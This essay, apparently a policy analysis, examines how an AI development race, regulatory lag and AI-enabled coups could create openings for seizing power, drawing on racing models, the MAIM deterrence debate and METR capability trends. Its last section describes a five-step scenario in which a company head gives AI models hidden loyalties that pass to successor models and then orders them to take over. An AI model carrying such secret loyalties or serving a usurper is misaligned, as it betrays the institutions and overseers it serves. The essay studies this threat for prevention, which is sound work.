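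The public is worried about AI. DG Trésor cites a 2025 survey in which 62 percent of French people thought AI put jobs at risk. In the United States, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties. This agreement across parties is mildly good news for stability. It creates pressure for a political response but does not yet give either party a reason to regard the other as an enemy. That could change if one party aligned itself with the AI companies, or if job losses fell mainly on one party's voters.

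Some people have attacked AI systems, though not in anything resembling the Swing riots. A crowd in San Francisco burned a driverless taxi during Lunar New Year celebrations in February 2024, and people protesting against immigration raids burned several more in Los Angeles in June 2025. The Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, which was partly about AI, is a better example of organised resistance by workers. The writers stopped work for almost five months and won limits on how studios could use AI, so in Huntington's terms, an institution absorbed their demands.

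The gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured widened by four percentage points in just under a year. At the same pace it would reach about 28 percent by mid-2028. That would be a serious problem for young people in office jobs, but it would leave most of the workforce unaffected. Similar losses among workers in their forties would be a better sign of coming disorder. They have mortgages and dependants, they vote in larger numbers, and many run the offices, courts and police stations that a government relies on.

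## How could the race to build AI create openings?

A government that saw job losses reaching its own officials could slow the use of AI through taxes, licences or bans, but pressure to keep up with rivals would discourage it from doing so. The same pressure discourages companies from spending time on safety work. Governments and companies may therefore take more risk than any of them wants, and some of those risks affect who controls soldiers, ministries and courts.

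### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and its only choice is a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

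A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If one team succeeds, the others get 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, teams think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, µ and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s* × *e*, or *s* here, so the team gains 0.01 × *s*. But it already had a one-in-two chance of winning, and if it wins, disaster is now 0.01 more likely, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.01 × ½. Cutting safety benefits a team as long as *s* is above ½, so both teams cut it to ½. The chance of disaster is then 50 percent, and neither team can do better by changing only its own choice, which game theorists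 call a Nash equilibrium.

With five teams, each expects to win only one time in five, so the extra risk lowers its expected payoff by only 0.01 × ⅕. The teams cut safety to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. Teams with more rivals are less cautious because a team is harmed by its own recklessness only if it wins. With *n* teams, the safety level is *s* = µ / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1.

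Knowing more about rivals also makes the race more dangerous. If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader can work out how much safety it can keep and still win, which is its lead over the second team divided by *e*. With two teams, the lead averages one third, so the chance of disaster is 67 percent. With five, the figures are one sixth and 83 percent. Teams that know nothing about capability can't tell when the race is close, so they can't respond to it.

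| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

These percentages are not forecasts. They all assume µ = 1, and the results depend on how much a team gains by skimping on safety compared with being more skilled. If µ were 2, two uninformed teams with *e* = 1 would take full precautions. As an exception to the rule about rivals, adding teams can reduce the risk if skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, because only weak teams then skimp on safety and a weak team seldom beats many others.

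The most questionable assumption is that the first team to finish takes nearly everything. RAND, an American policy research organisation, argues that firms or countries that don't finish first could pull ahead later if they are better at withstanding AI-caused disruption. An article in Lawfare argues that competition in AI has no finish line. But teams will cut corners if they merely believe that the winner takes everything. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) blames the danger of an all-out race on this belief.

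Armstrong and colleagues also leave out governments, which could punish a reckless team, and they let each team choose its safety level only once.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, changed its safety policy in February 2026, partly because of competition. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the new version dropped the company's original commitment to pause developing and deploying its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability. One executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes the company as arguing that if only some developers paused, "the developers with the weakest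 protections would set the pace".

Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that had less to do with rivals: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and one company may be unable to provide some of the strongest safeguards alone. It now separates what it will do regardless of what others do from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it promises to publish a risk report every three to six months.

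The original policy had also spread caution to other companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its publication in 2023. This could not happen in the model, where a precaution always lowers a team's chance of winning. Anthropic says that the safeguards it has introduced were not too burdensome, so perhaps companies copy precautions that burden them little and abandon those that burden them more. If so, voluntary promises are least reliable for the most dangerous systems.

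Breaking a promise can still hurt a company's reputation. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some of them concluded that no AI company's safety promises could be trusted, and many expected Anthropic to let safety interfere very little with its business plans. Such criticism discourages recklessness, but it does not remove the reason for changing the commitments, which is that a company that pauses alone may only fall behind.

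### Rushed adoption and secrecy

Armed forces that are afraid of falling behind may start relying on AI before they understand how it behaves. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns that an AI system in charge of deterrence could misread an ambiguous signal and escalate faster than people could follow. It cites a 2024 Stanford policy brief on simulated crises in which language models sometimes chose a full nuclear attack to de-escalate. This is weak evidence about current systems, because those models are now old and the crises were simulated, but a military buying AI in a hurry could miss a fault of this kind.

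For a seizure of power, it matters most who can change what a military system will do. In Petrograd in 1917, the garrison received different orders from the government and the Soviet. An army could be in a similar position if its officers gave the orders but a supplier, or a few officials with administrator access, decided which orders the software would carry out.

The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out in 2026 over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. When talks failed in February, the government declared the company a supply chain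 risk. A judge later sided with the Pentagon, writing that it had reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

Both sides had a point. A company that can switch off a military capability has power that no voter gave it. But mass surveillance and weapons that need no soldiers would be very useful to a leader trying to seize power, and a supplier that refuses to provide them is a check on that leader. With more time, the legislature could have decided which uses to permit before the military depended on the software.

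Racing also encourages secrecy. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals who expect the winner to dominate the world will hide their progress and may spread false information about it. In the racing model, teams are safer when they don't know one another's capabilities, but Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. Secrecy also hides AI projects from domestic overseers, because classification rules that keep out foreign spies also keep out most legislators, judges and journalists. Soldiers often abandon a coup after a visible sign that it is failing, and a takeover inside a classified programme might produce no such sign.

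This danger is still mostly in the future. Security at most AI companies is poor enough that secrets leak, and several large developers agreed to outside audits under the White House Accord of September 2026. Secrecy would probably increase sharply if a government took over the work.

### Merging the projects

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. In their example, going from five uninformed teams to two cuts the chance of disaster from 80 to 50 percent, and a single team has no reason to skimp on safety. This is a good argument for a joint national or international project if the main danger is an accident.

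Power is easier to seize when there is only one AI project to take over, just as the centralised Inca empire was easier to seize than the divided Maya. Someone who gained control of one of five competing developers would still face four others with comparable systems, but might face none if the five had merged. Leicht warns that hasty nationalisation on security grounds could entrench concentrated power.

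How the project began would also affect who controlled it. A project that a legislature had debated for years might have several keyholders and independent inspectors, while one that a frightened government put together in a month would probably have a director who reported to the head of state. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also objects that a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence would alarm rival states and invite sabotage, so it might speed up the race instead of ending it.

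Ownership of the computers needed to build AI is already concentrated, even without a merger. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. These companies compete with one another, but a government that wanted to combine their resources would need to give orders to only five boards.

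### Emergency powers and the growth of the executive

A foreign threat is one of the easiest justifications for emergency powers, and AI could create one that lasts for years. Some people who work on AI safety argue that a president could gain lasting control during a fast AI transition without giving a plainly illegal order. Presidents already have wide authority over national security, and most officials would want the president to stop foreign states, companies or AI systems from endangering the country. The president might take control of the largest data centres one month and restrict who can use the best models the next. Each step would have a plausible defence, and an official who objected would risk their career over something a court might later approve.

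On this argument, the usual restraints on a president would also weaken. Elections and lawsuits take months or years, so they would deter a president less if the balance of power could change permanently before the next election or ruling. A president who had collected such powers might also fear handing them to a successor. By the time the courts ruled, AI systems loyal to the president might have replaced many of the people who could refuse an order.

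American courts have sometimes stopped this kind of action quickly. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later, and he returned the mills. But in 1944 the court upheld the wartime order that removed Japanese Americans from the West Coast.

The courts also split over Anthropic, because the government had used two separate legal powers against it. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. It counts against the argument that the company could sue its own government, win one case and carry on working. But the rulings came six and seven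 months after the dispute began, and the Pentagon can still bar its contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

Legislatures vary in how easily they can end an emergency. In 2024, South Korea's National Assembly ended martial law within hours, which required only a simple majority. The US Congress has a much weaker power, because the president can veto a resolution that ends a national emergency. In 2019, both houses voted to end the emergency Donald Trump had declared at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution, and Congress lacked the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. South Korea's rule therefore looks like better protection against a president who declares an emergency over AI.

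Federalism is another kind of check, because state governments have their own police, courts and voters. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation argued in 2025 that the United States needed it to win the race against China. One lobbyist quoted in Lawfare claimed that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down". The Senate removed the ban from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1, and California and New York passed laws on advanced AI. In this case, most legislators did not accept the race as a reason to give up this check.

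State governments can also be easy to push aside. Prussia's large police force did not stop Papen from removing the state's government in 1932, and that government did not regain its power by going to court afterwards. American governors have a stronger position, partly because states run their own elections. In December 2025, the Supreme Court refused to let Trump deploy National Guard troops around Chicago against the governor's wishes while the case continued.

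These checks work best against a single visible act that someone has the standing and money to challenge, and less well against a long series of contracts, classifications and security orders that are each defensible. The argument is therefore fairly convincing about how a president could come to control advanced AI, but much less so about how he would then stay in office unlawfully, because cancelling an election or ignoring its result is a visible act. China has fewer such checks, since its courts and legislature answer to the Communist Party.

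### Attacking a rival's project

A country that expected a rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage might attack before that happened. Leicht compares this with Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 and Germany's decision to go to war in 1914. German generals feared that Russia would be too strong to beat once it had finished expanding its army and railways. The First World War helped to bring down the monarchies of Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, and gave the Bolsheviks the chance to seize power.

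Hendrycks and colleagues want to use the threat of such attacks to create stability. They propose a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They reason that no major power could trust another with sole control of superintelligence, so each would sabotage a rival's attempt to get it. The sabotage could start with spying and covert cyberattacks and escalate to open attacks on data centres, with missiles if necessary. If every state knew its project would be sabotaged, none would have much reason to bid for dominance.

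In the system they describe, states would discuss in advance which projects they would attack, inspect one another's facilities, and build data centres away from cities. The system is mainly meant to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, in which many AI systems carry out AI research without people.

The main objection is that states could not reliably tell when a rival had crossed the line. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear launch is a single, unmistakable event, whereas a company can hand its research to AI a little at a time. In an example from AI Frontiers, China stockpiles advanced chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and US officials mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence. Each side might also expect the other to attack by mistake, and so attack first. The threat of sabotage may also not be credible,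 because the United States has said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that these dangers come from the race and would exist without MAIM. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact line, since no state has shut down the US power grid with a cyberattack even though nobody knows exactly how the United States would retaliate.

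Poor visibility would probably be dangerous in any race. Vague warnings against attacking a power grid work partly because an attack would be obvious, so they may work less well against a change in how a laboratory does research, which would not be. Poor visibility could also delay a country's response. Delaney notes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that many influential people in China doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, so China might not react until it was too late.

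*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as promising but probably temporary. If developers protected their projects well against hacking and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, and the situation would become very unstable. Frelinger and Mueller suggest making countries better able to survive a rival's advances, so that falling behind would look less like a reason for war.

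Both sides of this dispute agree that a close race to superintelligence could lead to a preventive attack. A cyberattack that ruined a few months of training would probably have little effect on domestic politics. A missile strike on data centres might start a war, and it would disrupt government directly if ministries and armies relied on those data centres. People often rally behind their leaders when a foreign country attacks, so whoever was already in office would probably benefit first, though a long or losing war would be more useful to people outside government.

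### How close is the race?

Much of this pressure depends on the belief that China is close behind the United States. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) tested part of that belief for the research group Epoch AI. They used satellite images to count the cooling units at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. From that count, they worked out how much electricity the site's computers could use and estimated how many chips that would power.

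They estimated that the site has computing power equal to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000. The site is one of China's largest, but it has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, by this estimate, or about an eighth at the top of the range. Epoch AI also estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China. It estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

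A country can build capable AI with less computing power than its rivals. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had needed far less hardware than its US competitors, and Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the US. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips may make up around a third of China's computing power. Yew and Wen (2026) report in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* that China's rapid construction of power plants could help narrow the gap.

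Even so, the United States seems to have more room for caution than talk of a race with China suggests. In the version of the racing model where competitors know each other's capabilities, a leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is, and with a large enough lead it can take every precaution. American companies compete more closely with each other than with Chinese ones. China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so an American company that cuts corners is more likely to be worried about an American rival than a Chinese one. The US government could ease that pressure without China's agreement by imposing the same rules on all American AI companies.

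A wide gap is also dangerous because a country that is far behind, with little hope of catching up, may decide that sabotage or war is its only chance. Hendrycks and Khoja give the example of Russia, which has a weak AI industry and might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

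## How far do laws lag behind AI, and what can happen in the gap?

Common rules for American AI companies would take time to write, pass and enforce. If AI changes a lot in that time, the rules may cover systems that hardly anyone still uses, while somebody gains power through newer ones.

### Why laws come late

Legal scholars call the growing gap between fast technological change and slower legal change the "pacing problem." A software company can release a new version overnight, while a legislature has to notice a problem, agree on what it is, draft a bill and find a majority. An agency then has to hire people who understand the subject.

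The Collingridge dilemma explains why legislating early doesn't solve this problem. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge pointed out that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many firms and households rely on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The draft put heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, but had no rules for general-purpose models, which few people outside the field had used. OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months later, and negotiators added a chapter on such models before the act became law in 2024. They could do this only because they were still working on the act. If they had finished before ChatGPT's release, the law would have left out what soon became the most widely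 used kind of AI.

EU lawmakers try to make laws last by regulating a technology's uses and effects and avoiding technical detail. For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) asked 29 European experts in mid-2024 what would keep AI law up to date. The experts broadly agreed that enforcement would matter more than scope or technical wording. If they are right, the delay is longer than the date a law takes effect suggests, because the law changes little until there are inspectors to enforce it.

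Concentration of power was the risk to democracy that most worried these experts, and 55 percent of them chose it. That is only about a dozen people, because Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 people and 22 answered the first questionnaire. Only two of the 22 worked in industry.

### Seeing, responding and helping

Liu divides the delay between advances in AI and the laws that govern them into three lags. He studies robots and other machines that AI controls, and he admits that data on the newest kind are thin. His historical cases, Weimar Germany and late Tsarist Russia, are only illustrations. The three lags are still useful for thinking about AI software.

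Observational lag is the time it takes for a change to become reliably visible. When robots start moving goods around a warehouse, the workers may all keep their jobs, packing and checking the goods. Unemployment figures then don't change, even if hours and pay are starting to fall.

Institutional lag is the time between a confirmed signal and a substantive response. Liu counts a new enforceable duty, a formal review by a regulator, or funded help as substantive, but not a speech or a preliminary consultation. Distributive lag is the further time before help reaches the people or regions that are losing out.

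The first lag can be long. Brynjolfsson and colleagues published their first payroll estimates for young office workers in August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's release, and economists still disagree about how much of the change AI caused. The example also exposes a weakness in the definitions, because institutional lag starts only when somebody confirms the signal. A government that never confirmed anything would seem to have none. Liu partly corrects for this by also asking what share of the activity official reports cover.

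He proposes agreeing in advance on triggers for a review. In his warehouse example, a review starts if robots' working hours rise by more than 20 percent in a year while people's hours on the same tasks fall by more than 10 percent. A review would also start if one platform controlled more than half of the automated work in a regional market. These thresholds are illustrative. The same idea could help against a seizure of power. A legislature could order a review whenever one company's model handled more than half of a ministry's casework. Its members would then have settled the hard political argument before a crisis, while they had time to think.

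### What can change in sixteen months

On 2 August 2026, the EU was due to start applying its rules for high-risk AI systems in areas such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and border control. On 24 July 2026, it published an amendment that postponed these rules to 2 December 2027. Rules for AI in products such as machinery will now apply from August 2028.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated for METR that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. The first postponement lasts 16 months, so if the trend holds, the number of doublings during it is

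16 / 3.6 ≈ 4.4

and task length grows by a factor of 2^4.4, or a little over 20. The longest tasks that Kinniment and colleagues reported for public models would take a skilled person 27 hours. Twenty times that is 540 hours, or more than three months of full-time work.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. In January, METR (2026) had estimated longer doubling times, which give much less growth over the same period.

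| Basis of the estimate | Doubling time | Doublings in 16 months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 4.4 | About 22 times |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 4.3 months | 3.7 | About 13 times |
| January 2026, whole period from 2019 | 6.5 months | 2.5 | About 6 times |

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the measurement works. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It runs AI systems on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts each system's chance of success from how long the professionals took. A system's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent.

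A time horizon therefore measures how hard a task is rather than how long an AI system works on it, and the systems usually finish several times faster than people do. A system with a horizon of about two hours also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

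A twentyfold rise in this measure would not mean that AI had become twenty times as dangerous. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear measures of success, whereas real work often depends on colleagues, the history of the workplace and unstated aims. The people METR times are also new to each project, so they take longer than someone who knows it well.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with OpenAI's and Google's internal findings. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would not affect the growth rate, but Naam says the gap is widening.

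AI systems are also weaker at tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. But METR rates the newest models "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

Equal multiples of task length may not mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute the exponential trend.

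*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. If the 3.6-month doubling time were off by 10 percent, growth over 16 months could be anywhere from 16-fold to 31-fold.

The danger of a seizure of power also depends on how much access people give AI systems, and a longer time horizon does not by itself give them more. The risk could also rise in steps. If hacking a country's military networks required a model with a 200-hour horizon, the doubling that reached 200 hours would matter far more than the ones before it.

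Rapid change still makes it hard to write a rule that will fit when it takes effect, and even specialists struggle to predict the change. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March, METR had measured a new model at about 12 hours, up from five, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours was close to her original guess, although it came from a harder set of tasks. The March measurement had a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so it would have given a legislator little idea of what to expect by the end of the year.

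### The rules at the end of 2026

Congress has not passed a general law on the most capable AI models, so most American rules come from the states. The White House has added a voluntary agreement with six companies.

| Measure | Status | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
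| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | In force from the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
| White House Accord | Signed 29 September 2026; voluntary | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight |
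| EU high-risk rules | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Manage risks, keep records and provide human oversight |

The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each must form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and by then the companies also "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. They have set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

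The six companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They do not include Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle, three of the five companies that own most of the world's AI computing power. A voluntary promise would not end institutional lag as Liu defines it, because nobody can enforce it. But the White House is considering giving the agreement legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

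### Who commands the systems

The main provisions of these measures cover accidents and misuse by customers in some detail, but barely address who may command the most capable systems. They don't specify how many people must approve a change to a model's behaviour, or whether a chief executive may keep a private version without the usual safeguards. An auditor might find a secret loyalty of the kind Hadshar describes, but only if they looked for one.

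Internal use is a particular problem because the leading companies have stronger models than the ones they sell. California's law partly covers it. Large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models, and must send the state non-public summaries of their risk assessments. But the law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If an executive used AI to take control of a government without bloodshed, the takeover might not meet that definition.

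Laws limit government use of AI even less. The EU's AI Act exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, and the American state laws regulate developers, not presidents or generals. These rules therefore have the least effect on the systems that would be most useful in a self-coup.

A legislature could narrow this gap without predicting what AI will be able to do. It could require two people to approve any change to a military model's instructions and an independent body to keep a record of the changes. These rules would work equally well for a 20-hour system and a 500-hour one, so they are less vulnerable to the pacing problem than rules about particular capabilities.

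### Does delay make a seizure easier?

Slow regulation doesn't closely resemble any of the openings people have used to seize power in the past. It doesn't, for example, leave soldiers unsure whose orders to obey. Most of what a usurper would do, including hacking into ministries and ignoring an election result, is already illegal with or without AI. Liu similarly writes that governance lag does not imply a regulatory vacuum.

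When laws lag behind AI, somebody can gather standing power lawfully. Suppose one company's models come to run the payroll, logistics and communications of several ministries before the legislature has considered whether a single supplier should have so much access. This would not be a seizure of power, and it may work well for years. But if a war or a disputed election then created an opening, the company's leaders would be far better placed to use it than Pizarro was. Regulatory lag therefore supports the fifth premise, that someone able to exploit disorder will be present, more convincingly than it explains how the disorder would arise.

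Delay may also shift power to presidents and prime ministers, because they can act without waiting for a legislature. The EU's first rules for high-risk AI will apply six years and eight months after the Commission proposed them, while the White House Accord's first deadlines fell about three months after it was signed. The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) reports that on the day President Trump signed the accord, he also issued an executive order telling federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". The director of national intelligence, whom the president appoints, chairs the task force that negotiated the deadlines.

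A president who bargains with companies privately can be strict with one and lenient with another, and legislators may get used to leaving AI policy to him. So far this is much milder than Germany's rule by decree before 1933, because the accord gives Trump no new legal authority and a company could leave it without breaking the law. The comparison would become more worrying if the White House turned the accord into binding rules without Congress.

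Legislatures sometimes act quickly. Senator Scott Wiener added the main requirements of SB 53 to his bill in July 2025, and they took effect the following January. At METR's latest rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would roughly triple in six months, a much smaller change than the one during the EU's postponement. Wiener had a head start because his broader bill had been debated publicly at length before the governor vetoed it in 2024. Other states then had a model to copy, and Illinois enacted its law ten months after California. The later laws were also stricter, since New York shortened the deadline for reporting incidents and Illinois added audits.

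Trump has resisted these laws. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI rules in court. But he can't repeal a state law by executive order, and all three states went on to enact or keep theirs.

Even the EU acted quickly when it wanted to. The Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk AI in November 2025, and the postponement became law within eight months. Ojanen and colleagues see the Commission's proposals to loosen its technology rules as a response to growing geopolitical competition. Part of the delay is therefore a political choice made under pressure to compete, not an inability to keep up. The EU's speed is an encouraging sign that legislatures can respond quickly to an emergency, but it doesn't show that they will act before one happens.

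### Outside evaluators and the November elections

Outside evaluators can shorten observational lag without a new law. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff, and compared the evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations can publish independently, though OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays.

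These arrangements can produce information quickly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November, so the public learned within weeks what outsiders had concluded about work inside the company. But it didn't learn most of the reasons, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that the redactions had removed important evidence.

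Unlike bank examiners, whose regulator can fine or close a bank, METR can only publish, and it works inside Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to let it. This arrangement still helps protect against a plot by a few people in a company, because they have to worry that an outsider will notice and tell the public. It would be less useful if the company's leaders were the plotters, since they could end it, but the sudden removal of the evaluators would at least be a visible warning.

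Voters also had a chance to respond in the elections of November 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Candidates from both parties had campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. AI does not seem to have decided many races, but groups that supported AI safety did well and the industry's campaign groups did poorly. Giving the president's opponents control of the legislature is an ordinary check on executive power, and it worked normally during very rapid progress in AI.

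Democrats take control in January 2027. A new law would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, but committees can investigate without his agreement. The law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas on AI. A committee could ask which departments and military commands depend on a single company's models, and who can change the instructions those models follow. The administration could refuse to answer and fight the subpoenas in court for months, but Congress would learn from the refusal where to investigate.

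## Who could use an opening, and how much disorder would they need?

Anyone who can change a military AI system's instructions may be able to use it to take power. Usurpers have always had to persuade other people to help them, or at least to stay out of the way. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI would remove much of this need, so that a small group or even one person could take over an established democracy. They mean AI that beats the best human experts at skills such as hacking, strategy and weapons design, and robots that can do a soldier's job.

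### Doing without people

Large projects usually need a lot of people. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile on the careers advice website 80,000 Hours, cites the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon, which needs about 1.5 million. A coup needs far fewer, but they have to risk prison or death. Davidson and colleagues describe three features of advanced AI that could let it replace these people.

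The simplest is what the report calls singular loyalty, where AI systems do the work of soldiers and officials and obey one person. Human soldiers sometimes refuse unlawful orders, but machines would refuse only if somebody had designed them to. In one of the report's scenarios, an army buys robots in a hurry during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief, so the developers train them to follow both him and the law, without settling which comes first if the two conflict. Some of the robots would then carry out an illegal order, even though nobody was planning a coup when the army bought them.

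A better rule is hard to write. If robots judge for themselves what is legal, they may refuse a lawful order in the middle of a war. In a constitutional crisis, the president, the courts and the legislature may all disagree about what the law requires. The robots may also know less about the situation than a human officer would, which would make them easier to deceive. A leader with good AI advisers could privately test thousands of legal arguments and use the one most likely to convince the robots.

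AI systems loyal only to him would have solved some of the problems that defeated Wolfgang Kapp in 1920, when officials ignored him and a general strike shut down Berlin. They could have issued his decrees and paid his troops, but without capable robots they could not have driven the trams or kept the gasworks running. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that manual work may become more valuable for a time, because it is harder to automate than office work. For some years, then, a usurper might be able to replace clerks but still need electricians, so strikes by manual workers would still have some force.

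AI systems could also have secret loyalties. Like a spy, such a system would appear to serve the institution that uses it while working for somebody else. Davidson and colleagues think that the head of an AI company is best placed to arrange this, and they describe how it could happen:

1. The company hands most of its research to AI systems, so few employees see how it builds new models.
2. The chief executive tells the research systems to give the next model a hidden loyalty to him.
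3. That model helps to build its successors and passes the loyalty on to them.
4. Ministries and armed forces buy the later models, or buy weapons that those models designed.
5. The chief executive orders the systems to take over, or to ignore the government's orders.

Hitler needed Papen to let him into government, and Papen knew whom he was inviting. If AI systems were secretly loyal to a usurper, officials who adopted them would be letting him in without knowing it. He would also need few human accomplices, so fewer people might expose the plot.

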